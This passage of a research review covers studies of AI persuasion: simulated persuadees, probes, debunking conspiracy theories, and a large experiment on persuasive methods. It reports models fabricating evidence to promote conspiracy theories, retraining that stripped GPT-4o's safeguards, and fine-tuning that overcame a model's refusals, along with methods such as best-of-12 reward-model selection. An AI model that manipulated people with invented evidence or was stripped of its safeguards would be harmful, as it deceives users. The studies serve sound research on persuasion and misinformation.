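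In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) first had real people argue with GPT-5 and report their belief after every message. Of the 84 people whose belief changes they compared, 44 hardly changed their belief. The other 40 changed theirs a lot early on, then gradually returned part of the way to their original belief.

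The researchers then built a simulated person around a Bayesian network, a set of linked beliefs with a probability for each and rules for how a change in one affects the others. For the proposition that social media are making people stupid, a linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. If the persuader cites studies on attention, the simulator works as follows:

1. A language model splits the message into separate claims. It scores how far each supports the persuader's side, which beliefs it bears on, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
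2. Software nudges the probabilities of those beliefs, with a bigger nudge if the simulated person is a type that responds to that kind of appeal. The change carries over to the main proposition.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

The language model still writes the words, but explicit rules determine how far each claim moves the belief.

To compare the Bayesian network with an ordinary prompted model, Moore and colleagues tried a persuader that only repeated that the proposition was true, or false. In one case, on whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, GPT-5's arguments moved the prompted model's stated belief by 0.3 points out of 100, while repetition moved it by 89. The researchers also ranked six persuaders, five of them recent language models. The repeating persuader came second when the prompted model played the persuadee, and last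 when the Bayesian network did. A chatbot trained against the prompted model could therefore learn to just repeat itself.

It's less clear that the Bayesian version is a good model of people. A language model rated its conversations 81.3 out of 100 for human-likeness, against 80.0 for real people's and 64.7 for the prompted model's, but it is doubtful whether language models can judge how people change their minds. When the researchers compared the simulators' final beliefs with those of real people who had started from similar views, the average error was almost the same, at 0.143 for the Bayesian version and 0.145 for the prompted one. They also didn't test the repeating persuader on real people. Most would probably have ignored it, but that is an assumption.

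*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested prompted models against a record of real changes of mind. On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and publicly credit replies that changed it. The study used 3,016 pairs of replies, with one credited reply and one uncredited reply in each pair. Eight models played the original poster and said whether each reply would change their view. Guessing would be right half the time. GPT-5.5 did best, at about 59%, which corrected for guessing gives κ = (0.59 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.18. GPT-4o mini did worst, with a κ of 0.08.

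Some of this is noise in the human record. Posters gave no credit to replies they never opened, however good, and people would also struggle to guess what changed a stranger's mind. But noise doesn't explain why the models differed so much. Judging by their error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite must have accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about a third, when the right answer was half. A researcher's choice of model could therefore make the public look gullible or stubborn.

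The models also responded to different things than people did. Replies that brought in new material did better with people and worse with the models, and the models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to credibility. Simulated people may be good enough for finding faults in an experiment before real participants see it, but not yet for measuring how persuasive a chatbot is.

### Looking for persuasion inside a model

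A model's language representation of a conversation can hold information that the model never puts into words. A linear probe is a simple formula for extracting it. The probe multiplies one of the representation's lists of numbers, h, by a list of weights, w, adds a constant, b, and converts the result into a probability:

p(persuaded) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained their probes on Llama 3.2, an openly available model with 3 billion parameters. They used only about 100 conversations per category, all generated by GPT-4o. They then ran the 2019 donation dialogues through Llama and applied the probes after each turn.

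In one dialogue, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the persuadee wrote "I just can't see doing that". It rose again at "Have a nice day!", because the probe scored a friendly goodbye like agreement. Across the dataset, the probe best distinguished successful from unsuccessful conversations around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people usually said whether they would donate. It did worse when given the rest of the conversation. In dialogues where GPT models played both sides, it did best at the very end, because the simulated persuadees, unlike real ones, usually resisted until the last turn or two.

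Other probes estimated the persuadee's personality, with mixed results. One classified a question about the charity as a sign of disagreeableness. Still, the probes' estimates showed a link between extraversion and emotional appeals, both in the donation dialogues, where Wang and colleagues had found it in 2019, and in the dialogues between GPT models. Jaipersaud and colleagues give this link little weight because extraversion is hard to judge from text.

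The experiment shows less than the paper's title suggests. Llama didn't take part in any of these conversations, and in the donation dialogues both speakers were human. The probes show that a model's representation of a conversation contains clues about whether persuasion is working, but not how a language model persuades or whether it keeps track of someone's resistance while arguing with them. To learn that, researchers would have to probe the persuader itself during the conversation, which Jaipersaud and colleagues expect to be the most useful application. This would take little extra compute, since the persuader has to compute its representations anyway, so a company could in principle check every conversation for signs of manipulation.

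The test data also has problems. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write extra unsuccessful conversations because most of the real ones were successful. A probe can only work from what people wrote, and people often promised to donate but didn't.

### Closed models that change

Outside researchers can't probe a model if they can reach it only through a company's website, and sometimes they can't reach it at all. *How "open" are the conversations with open-domain chatbots?* (2022) tested the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot because Meena wasn't available. BlenderBot took about 30 seconds per reply on the researchers' computer.

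A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o. The one from August 2024 moved opinions by 8.62 points, and the one from March 2025 by 11.76. That difference is about as large as the entire effect in Argyle and colleagues' experiments. Someone who repeated a study with "GPT-4o" half a year later and got a different result couldn't tell whether the original was a fluke or OpenAI had changed the model. Recording the exact version, as Moore and colleagues do, solves this only until the developer withdraws that version. After that, researchers can't test the model on new participants, but they can still reanalyse what the original participants read if the transcripts were published.

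Researchers can keep a copy of an open model permanently, but they also need to know how the software chose its words. Microsoft's researchers had released DialoGPT without the program that did this, so Adiwardana and colleagues had to rebuild it from a description. Such details can strongly affect how people judge a model's replies. When Roller and colleagues compared BlenderBot with and without a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, judges preferred the longer replies 83% of the time.

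### Which uses need a large model

Probing worked with a 3-billion-parameter model, so a university lab could do it. LaMDA suggests that checking claims may depend as much on search as on model size, but the fact-checkers validated only GPT-4o and its search version, and a smaller model would need its own validation. A bigger model seems a poor way to improve simulated persuadees, since GPT-5.5 did best on the Reddit test and still did badly, while Moore and colleagues' Bayesian simulator ran on the small "mini" version of GPT-5.4.

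Persuading is the most demanding role for a model, which has to follow detailed instructions, know the subject and answer whatever the participant brings up. Larger models are somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But Hackenburg and colleagues also got a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to match the persuasiveness of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At every turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and a fine-tuned GPT-4o chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive, so the method still used a large model.

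## Conversations that weaken or strengthen belief in conspiracy theories

A conspiracy theory explains events as the work of powerful people plotting in secret. Many psychologists have argued that believers hold on to such theories because the theories meet a need, such as feeling in control or belonging to a group. If so, evidence should hardly change their minds. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested another explanation, that believers had rarely heard a good answer to the particular evidence that convinced them.

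### Answering the believer's own evidence

In two experiments, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized the theory in a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only those who rated it above 50, then randomly assigned them to chat with the model about either the theory or a neutral subject. For chats about the theory, the researchers gave the model the person's rating and evidence and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them that they were wrong. The chat had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew that they were talking to an AI.

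In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7), and in the second by 12.3 points more. The reduction was about a fifth of the initial belief. After the conversations in the first experiment, 27.4% of the treated group rated their theory below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The model also reduced belief in theories about the 2020 US election and COVID-19, where people might be expected to resist persuasion. Among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview, the effect was only 5.8 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be close to zero.

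The researchers contacted the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. About 14% didn't reply. Even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

GPT-4 Turbo achieved this almost entirely with accurate claims. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the checked claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

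These figures come from the original paper, which contained errors. In June 2026, *Science* published a warning to readers, summarised in Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The authors had not screened participants quite as the paper described, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. In September they added corrected files to the study's data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the authors still report a drop of about 20% that lasts two months. Independent replication is better reassurance than a reanalysis by the same team, and the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results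 in two experiments of their own.

### Why a general rebuttal can miss

A chatbot can ask people why they believe a conspiracy theory and respond to the reason they give. One person may think the moon landing was faked because the flag seems to wave, and another because the photographs show no stars. A leaflet that explains only the flag gives the second person no reason to change their mind.

People who believe the same conspiracy theory often give different reasons for it. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory. Of these, 112 wrote about the "Great Replacement", a supposed plot to replace white Christians. Of the claims they made in support of it, 60% were each made by only one person. Anyone writing a general rebuttal would have had to guess most of these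 claims in advance.

In that experiment, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered belief by 13.1 points more than a neutral chat did, and by 9.3 points more than a notice that called the belief a dangerous conspiracy theory. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, got a similar result with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election, when they compared conversations with a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. But neither the notice nor the statement gave any evidence, so both were weak comparisons.

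In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) report experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Some participants discussed their theory about the event with a language model, while others read a list of the known facts. The conversation lowered belief by 5.6 points more than the list in the Trump experiment and 6.5 points more in the Kirk one. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of answering someone's own reasons, because the list also wasn't interactive and contained no counterarguments.

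Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories, and more on pointing out that an unanswered question isn't proof of a plot. Belief still fell by about 7 points more than after an unrelated chat, roughly half the effect found in the 2024 experiments.

### Taking away the facts, or changing the speaker

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people to find out which part mattered. Belief still fell when participants knew that the AI aimed to change their minds, when the AI was brief, and when it gave facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief did not fall measurably when the AI had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. With perhaps 150 people per version, the study could have missed a small effect, but evidence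 clearly accounted for most of the drop in belief.

Whether people think they are talking to a human or an AI usually matters less, as the experiments on AI labels showed, but the COVID-19 chatbot that Ballot and colleagues tested was more persuasive when people thought it was human. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would see a machine as impartial. Instead, participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), warning people that a model was politically biased made it less persuasive, which also suggests that perceived impartiality matters. The neutrality ratings are weaker evidence than the warnings, because Ballot and colleagues collected them after the conversation, and people who have just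 been persuaded may be inclined to call their partner fair.

### Models that argued for the theory

The 2024 experiments showed that a model can talk people out of conspiracy theories with evidence that is nearly all true. In the 2026 experiments described earlier, Costello and colleagues tested whether a model could also talk people into them. Each of the 3,996 American participants named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, which left room for it to rise or fall. The model then argued for or against the theory.

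One participant was initially 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o agreed with the theory and made up evidence for it, the participant was 99% sure and wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power.

That was an extreme case. The table shows the average changes, in points. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every row except the third.

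| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |

Among the models that were free to lie, three were more persuasive when promoting the theory and two when debunking it, so truth had no consistent advantage. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' theories false and 2% true. There is also no sign that models that lied more were more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but it raised belief less. The models differ in many other ways, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lying.

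In the experiment with safeguards removed, participants also rated the arguments of the model that misled them as stronger than those of the debunking model, at 4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5. They found the misleading model more informative and more collaborative, and no more biased. Their trust in AI in general rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.37 after debunking. That gap is small, and in the repeat with standard GPT-4o it wasn't quite statistically significant. Participants gave all these ratings before the researchers revealed the deception. They had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that agreed with them may simply have been more pleasant to talk to.

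### The argument that evidence favours truth

Before these results, there was a reasonable case that persuasive AI would on balance make people's beliefs more accurate:

1. AI conversations change minds mainly by presenting evidence.
2. People are moved more by good evidence than by bad.
3. True conclusions have more good evidence behind them than false ones.
4. AI makes evidence cheap to find and present, so either side can make its best case.
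5. Therefore, AI conversations will tend to move people toward the truth.

The 2026 experiments mainly weaken the second premise. People may well respond to how good evidence looks, but an invented study can look as good as a real one to someone without time to check it. Each conversation with GPT-4o took five or six minutes and contained about a dozen specific, checkable claims. A friendly tone may make people even less suspicious. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a study in which people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong".

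The fourth premise is true but helps less than it seems to, because AI also makes it easy to invent evidence. The first premise holds up, at least for debunking, given what happened when the model had to argue without facts.

The third premise also holds up. The accuracy instruction is its best test because it limited both debunking and promotion to evidence the model thought was true. Under that instruction, debunking worked much better than promotion, partly because GPT-4o didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When Costello and colleagues excluded the theories it wouldn't argue for, debunking was still ahead by 3.1 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 6.1. So true conclusions probably have better true evidence behind them, but the advantage may be slight, because a model can also mislead by choosing among true facts.

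### Where truth did better

In the first of the 2026 experiments, debunking moved 16% of participants by 40 points or more, while promotion moved 7% that far. Since the average effects were about equal, promotion must have made up the difference with smaller shifts. It seems to have convinced many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon it. The scale could explain part of this, since the average participant started at 55 and had more room to fall than to rise. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but they found the same pattern in the later experiment with four newer models.

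Corrections also worked. After the model had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it might have used false information, and a fresh copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The participant who had reached 99% on the aircraft theory ended at 10%. But conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came within minutes and the correcting model had the whole transcript and the first model's instructions. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would usually have to notice the problem before seeking a correction.

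Debunking had its clearest advantage over promoting a conspiracy theory in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When Claude, Grok and Gemini promoted the theory, the share who would post in favour rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately suspect. If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs learned from a chatbot would spread less readily than corrections.

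### Accuracy instructions and refusals

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but did not detectably weaken its debunking. In conversations where the model was told to promote a theory but didn't, belief fell by 14.4 points. When it did promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as the standard model's.

A company that wants its chatbot to be honest can easily add this instruction. The instruction does little to stop someone who wants to mislead, because whoever runs the chatbot writes its instructions and can leave this one out.

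OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received the same prompt as Claude, Grok and Gemini, with permission to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false. People assigned to hear the case for their theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

An operator can't remove GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote conspiracy theories by editing the prompt, but can switch to another company's model. The other three models tested attempted to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations. Retraining might also remove the reluctance, though the experiment didn't try this on GPT-5.2. Researchers had used retraining to remove GPT-4o's safeguards, but the standard version was just as willing to promote conspiracy theories, so those safeguards had little effect on its willingness. The result shows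 that a capable model can decline to promote conspiracy theories and still debunk them, and whether models do so is a policy choice for their developers.

Because GPT-5.2 argues against nearly every conspiracy theory it is asked to support, it could also talk people out of believing a true one. The experiments included too few true theories to show how often that would happen.

### What short trials leave out

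In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that this research reduces persuasion to the difference between two ratings, often taken minutes apart. They want researchers to study longer-term changes and what people think of the chatbot while talking to it. In the transcripts of the 2024 experiments, they found participants who dismissed the model as gullible, including one who told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." The average change in ratings can hide such people, and they worry that arguing with them could strengthen their belief.

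The follow-up data are fairly good evidence against the complaint about time. Besides the two-month result from 2024, there is a follow-up by Rabb and colleagues, who contacted their 1,224 participants again after 35 to 44 days and received 896 replies. In the group that had talked to the debunking model, average belief fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then rose to 70.3 at the follow-up. Four-fifths of the drop therefore remained, but the researchers estimate that only 49% of the original effect was left, mostly because belief in the control group had also fallen in the meantime.

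It is less clear whether these conversations also reduce belief in conspiracy theories about new events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on one of Trump's properties and was later charged with attempted assassination. People who had earlier talked to the debunking model had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about this incident. After the Kirk experiment, Costello, Rabb and colleagues preregistered a similar test about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no significant effect on beliefs about the shooting. General belief in conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but the uncertainty interval almost reached zero.

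These findings don't answer the complaint about what happens during the conversation. Follow-up surveys can show that an average effect lasted, but not why some people resisted. The evidence on the most committed believers is mixed. Rabb and colleagues found a weaker effect among the quarter of participants who believed most strongly in antisemitic conspiracy theories overall, while Hopkins and colleagues found the largest drops among the strongest believers in election fraud. It is also unclear who would talk to such a chatbot without being paid. Rabb and colleagues call this a central challenge and suggest building debunking into search engines and social media, or advertising the public version at DebunkBot.com.

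These experiments have no follow-up data on beliefs that a model instilled. Costello and colleagues corrected the false claims before participants left, as research ethics required, so they could not find out whether the new beliefs would have lasted two months or faded within days.

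## The experiment with 77,000 people on what makes a model persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes a model persuasive on political questions, such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Unlike most conspiracy theories, these questions have decent arguments on either side. The researchers ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, using 19 models and 707 policy statements, and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once. Judging by account numbers on the recruitment site, 42,357 individuals took part.

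Participants answered three questions about a policy on scales from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. Then they talked to a model instructed to argue for one side without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. If they already agreed, it tried to make them agree more. They could stop after two turns without losing pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The control group chatted about subjects such as dogs or working from home. Averaged over everything the researchers tried, a conversation moved opinions 9.4 points towards the model's side, and 15.2 points among people who disagreed at first.

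The researchers randomly assigned the model, its instructions, any extra method for making it persuasive and its access to personal data, so these factors caused the differences in persuasion between the groups. The number and accuracy of the factual claims depended on what the model wrote, so their links to persuasion are correlations. The link between model size and persuasion is also a correlation, because models of different sizes usually differ in other ways too.

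### Conversation against a static message

Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more. The larger GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved them 3.60 points more, a gain of 52%. The paper gives GPT-4o's gain as 41%, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. This comparison is experimental, but it doesn't separate the benefit of being able to reply from the benefit of spending longer on the subject.

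A month later, the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. Among people who answered the follow-up to the first experiment, the effect of a GPT-4o conversation had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, and the effect of the static message from 6.1 to 3.0. These estimates are imprecise, so conversation could still have been ahead by a point or more. But a campaign trying to change votes a month ahead has less reason to prefer a chatbot to a leaflet than the immediate results suggest. The researchers did not run a one-month follow-up for GPT-4.5.

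### Model scale

To estimate the effect of scale, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a straight line to the persuasive effects of 17 models against the logarithm of the computation used to train them:

persuasive effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computation)

Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with an additional 1.59-point shift in opinion (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved opinions by 1.2 points, while the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama moved them by 8.7.

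The line is steeper, at 1.83 points, for openly available models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. It is nearly flat, at 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85), for models that companies trained with their own secret methods. Grok 3, probably the largest model in the experiments, moved opinions by 9.1 points, while the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved them by 11.8. That version also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, more than the 3.2 points the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either version, but they are probably the same size, so the likely cause is the later training OpenAI gave them.

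The horizontal positions of the company models are also guesswork. The main paper puts GPT-4o's training computation at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but a table in its supplement gives a figure four times as high.

*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier experiment that found "sharply diminishing returns" to model size for static messages. The researchers showed 25,982 Americans messages on ten issues, written by people or by one of 24 models. An increase of one in the natural logarithm of a model's parameter count went with a gain of 1.26 points, which works out to 2.9 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Both experiments found the same kind of curve, though the earlier paper describes it as a ceiling and the later one as a reliable return. Their slopes aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one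 is based on parameters and the later one on computation.

The 2024 study is useful mainly for its explanation of why size helped. The researchers scored each message on whether it was legible, on topic and on the assigned side. Small models often failed at this. Once the researchers adjusted for these scores, size was no longer significantly associated with persuasion. The best models already had perfect scores, so the researchers expected little further gain from size. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model significantly beat the messages that people had written. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and it covers only 24 models, but it fits the later results quite well. Size seems to help until a model can do the task properly. Arguing one side for ten turns is harder than writing 200 words, so size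 may keep helping up to larger models in conversation.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The largest gain from any single method, 51%, came from a reward model, a second model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be. Hackenburg and colleagues made it by further training GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the reward model to predict, from the part before the cut, how much the person's opinion would move by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message, whether the person would give the latest reply a thumbs-up, and how the person would rate the conversation. These extra tasks made it harder for the reward model to do well by memorising its examples.

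In the second experiment, the reward model worked like this:

1. The participant sends a message, perhaps objecting that facial recognition will flag innocent people.
2. The persuading model writes 12 different replies. One might give an error rate, another might tell the story of a missing child, and a third might ask what error rate would be acceptable.
3. The reward model reads the conversation with each reply added in turn and predicts the final change in opinion.
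4. The software sends the reply with the highest prediction and discards the other 11. The process starts again when the participant answers.

The paper counts the method as post-training, but it only filters what the persuading model writes and doesn't change the model itself.

Using a reward model worked best on the open models. It raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's effect on opinions from 5.93 points to 8.97, a 51% gain, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama's from 7.64 to 9.76. In the same experiment, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.55 points without a reward model. GPT-4o had taken an estimated 50 times as much computation to train as the small Llama.

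A weak model can catch up this way because only one of its 12 replies needs to be good, and picking out a good reply is easier than reliably writing one. If the replies' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20, the number used in the third experiment, only 1.9. The gain in persuasion also depends on how much the replies vary and how well the reward model's scores match their true effect. The companies' models gained just 0.63 points on average, possibly because their replies vary less.

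Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. That is plausible, but their own system needed tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, and its reward model ran on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could refuse to host such a model, and the experiment didn't test whether an open model could judge replies equally well. On the other hand, the reward model chose only among replies to the same instructions, and the researchers think a version that could also switch strategy would do better.

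### Training on persuasive examples

The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained the Llama models on 9,270 conversations from the first experiment in which opinions had moved much further than expected, given the participant and the issue. This added only 0.26 points, which was not statistically significant. A big change of mind in one conversation may have more to do with the person than with the arguments, so many of these conversations probably succeeded by luck. The reward model also learned from unsuccessful conversations, which should have made it easier to distinguish good arguments from luck.

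Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues got a different result in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026). They tested static texts on 835 Americans, each of whom read about ten political issues. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that another developer had made less likely to refuse requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they first trained it on conspiracy websites, which overcame the refusals. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments. Finally, they used preference optimisation, in which the model sees two arguments for the same claim and learns to favour the one that had changed readers' minds more.

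Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments raised the effect by 0.30 standard deviations over the model trained only on conspiracy websites. Preference optimisation added 0.03, which was not significant. Its preference pairs came from the same dataset as the fine-tuning examples, so the model may have had little left to learn from them.

The fine-tuning result probably doesn't contradict the larger experiment's finding, because the two studies started with such different models. Hackenburg and colleagues used models that could already hold a decent conversation, while Dalmiere and colleagues used one that had learned to write like a conspiracy website. The persuasive examples may mainly have taught that model to write a proper argument.

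Their result for GPT-4 is harder to believe. Its personalised texts had no more effect than neutral ones, while GPT-4 Turbo's messages were among the most persuasive in the 2024 experiment. A supplementary regression does show GPT-4's texts outperforming neutral ones at low, medium and high levels of initial agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the nearly identical averages. The study also wasn't preregistered, so it should carry much less weight than the larger experiment.

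### What the instructions changed

Each persuading model received one of eight instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. The table shows how each instruction compared, on average across the experiments, with simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. The last column gives the average number of fact-checkable claims per conversation in the third experiment.

| Instruction | What the model should do | Difference in effect (points) | Claims |
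|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present facts and evidence, especially new ones | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixture | Switch between the other strategies as it sees fit | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Pile up different arguments and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as it can | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | −0.02 | 6.9 |
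| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the person's values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information instruction moved opinions by a total of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic instruction. The instructions were randomly assigned, so their wording caused the difference. Anyone who can write a prompt can use this kind of instruction for free.

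Deep canvassing comes from door-to-door campaigning, where volunteers have used it to reduce prejudice. Its poor result here doesn't mean that it fails when people use it. Participants may not believe that a chatbot is really listening, and those who leave after a few turns may miss the arguments. The storytelling result may not apply to people either, since a story about someone the chatbot "spoke to recently" may not be very moving.

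### Personal data

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons. In the later experiments they added age, gender, education, party and other details. They tried using this information in the model's instructions, in the fine-tuning examples and in the reward model's input. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added as much as one point.

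This is the benefit of knowing about someone in advance. Every model could also adapt to what the person wrote during the conversation, but the experiment didn't measure how much that helped. For example, if someone says they have been burgled twice, that tells the chatbot more about their view of policing than their age does.

Earlier evidence on personalisation was mixed. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) reports that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's personality or politics influenced their attitudes and intentions, while Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for tailored arguments. The best-known evidence in favour comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans argue randomly assigned sides in ten-minute debates against either GPT-4 or another participant.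 Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Some opponents knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

People who debated a version of GPT-4 that had their personal data had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's view than people who debated a human without such data (interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 1.812 / 2.812, or 64.4%, so when one opponent was more persuasive than the other, it was the AI 64.4% of the time.

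The 81.2% combines two differences, between an AI and a human and between having personal data and not having it. Dalmiere and colleagues mistook it for the effect of personalisation alone when they used it to decide how many participants they needed. That effect is the difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that difference as significant too, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrected a calculation error. The new estimate is that the data raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to 127.6%. The true effect could be very large or zero, and the small effect in the British experiments is well within that interval.

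The study was too small to settle the matter, with 150 debates in each of the four main conditions. But the format might also have made personal data more useful. GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had room for few arguments. Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data affected which points it raised, since its style hardly changed. A model that can present 20 facts in a conversation depends less on choosing the right one. The debaters also had to defend a position themselves, which tended to harden their views, except when they faced GPT-4 with access to their personal data. It would take a larger experiment to test whether personal data helps more when messages are short.

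### Counting claims

The researchers' main explanation for why some methods worked better than others is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. GPT-4o counted the claims, leaving out common knowledge. Across the eight instructions, claim density and persuasion had a correlation of 0.77, though the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99 because there were so few instructions. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The reward model's effects followed the same pattern: it made the Llama models both more persuasive and more likely to state facts, but changed the companies' models little in either respect.

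The researchers measured the overall strength of the link by using software to predict the claim density of each combination of model, instruction and other settings. Predicted claim density explained 44% of the differences in persuasion between combinations, and 75% among the companies' models. These percentages apply to differences between versions of the chatbot, not to why one person changed their mind and another didn't.

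The experiment randomized the instructions but not the number of claims. The information instruction also told the model to clear up misconceptions, cite experts and use analogies, and any of these could have made it more persuasive. The results for the norms instruction are another reason not to rely on the number of claims alone. In the third experiment, it produced 12.0 claims per conversation, almost as many as the debate instruction, yet it was 0.9 points less persuasive than the basic instruction, which produced 4.3. At 0.30 points per claim, it should have been 2.3 points more persuasive. Telling people that many others support a policy apparently persuades them less than telling them what the policy does.

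A better test would change the number of claims directly. A later experiment came closer to this by slowing the AI down in debates against people. Other work has found that claim density does not predict whether people act on what they heard. But it is still the best single explanation of these results for opinions measured right after a chat, and participants' ratings of how much they learned show a similar pattern.

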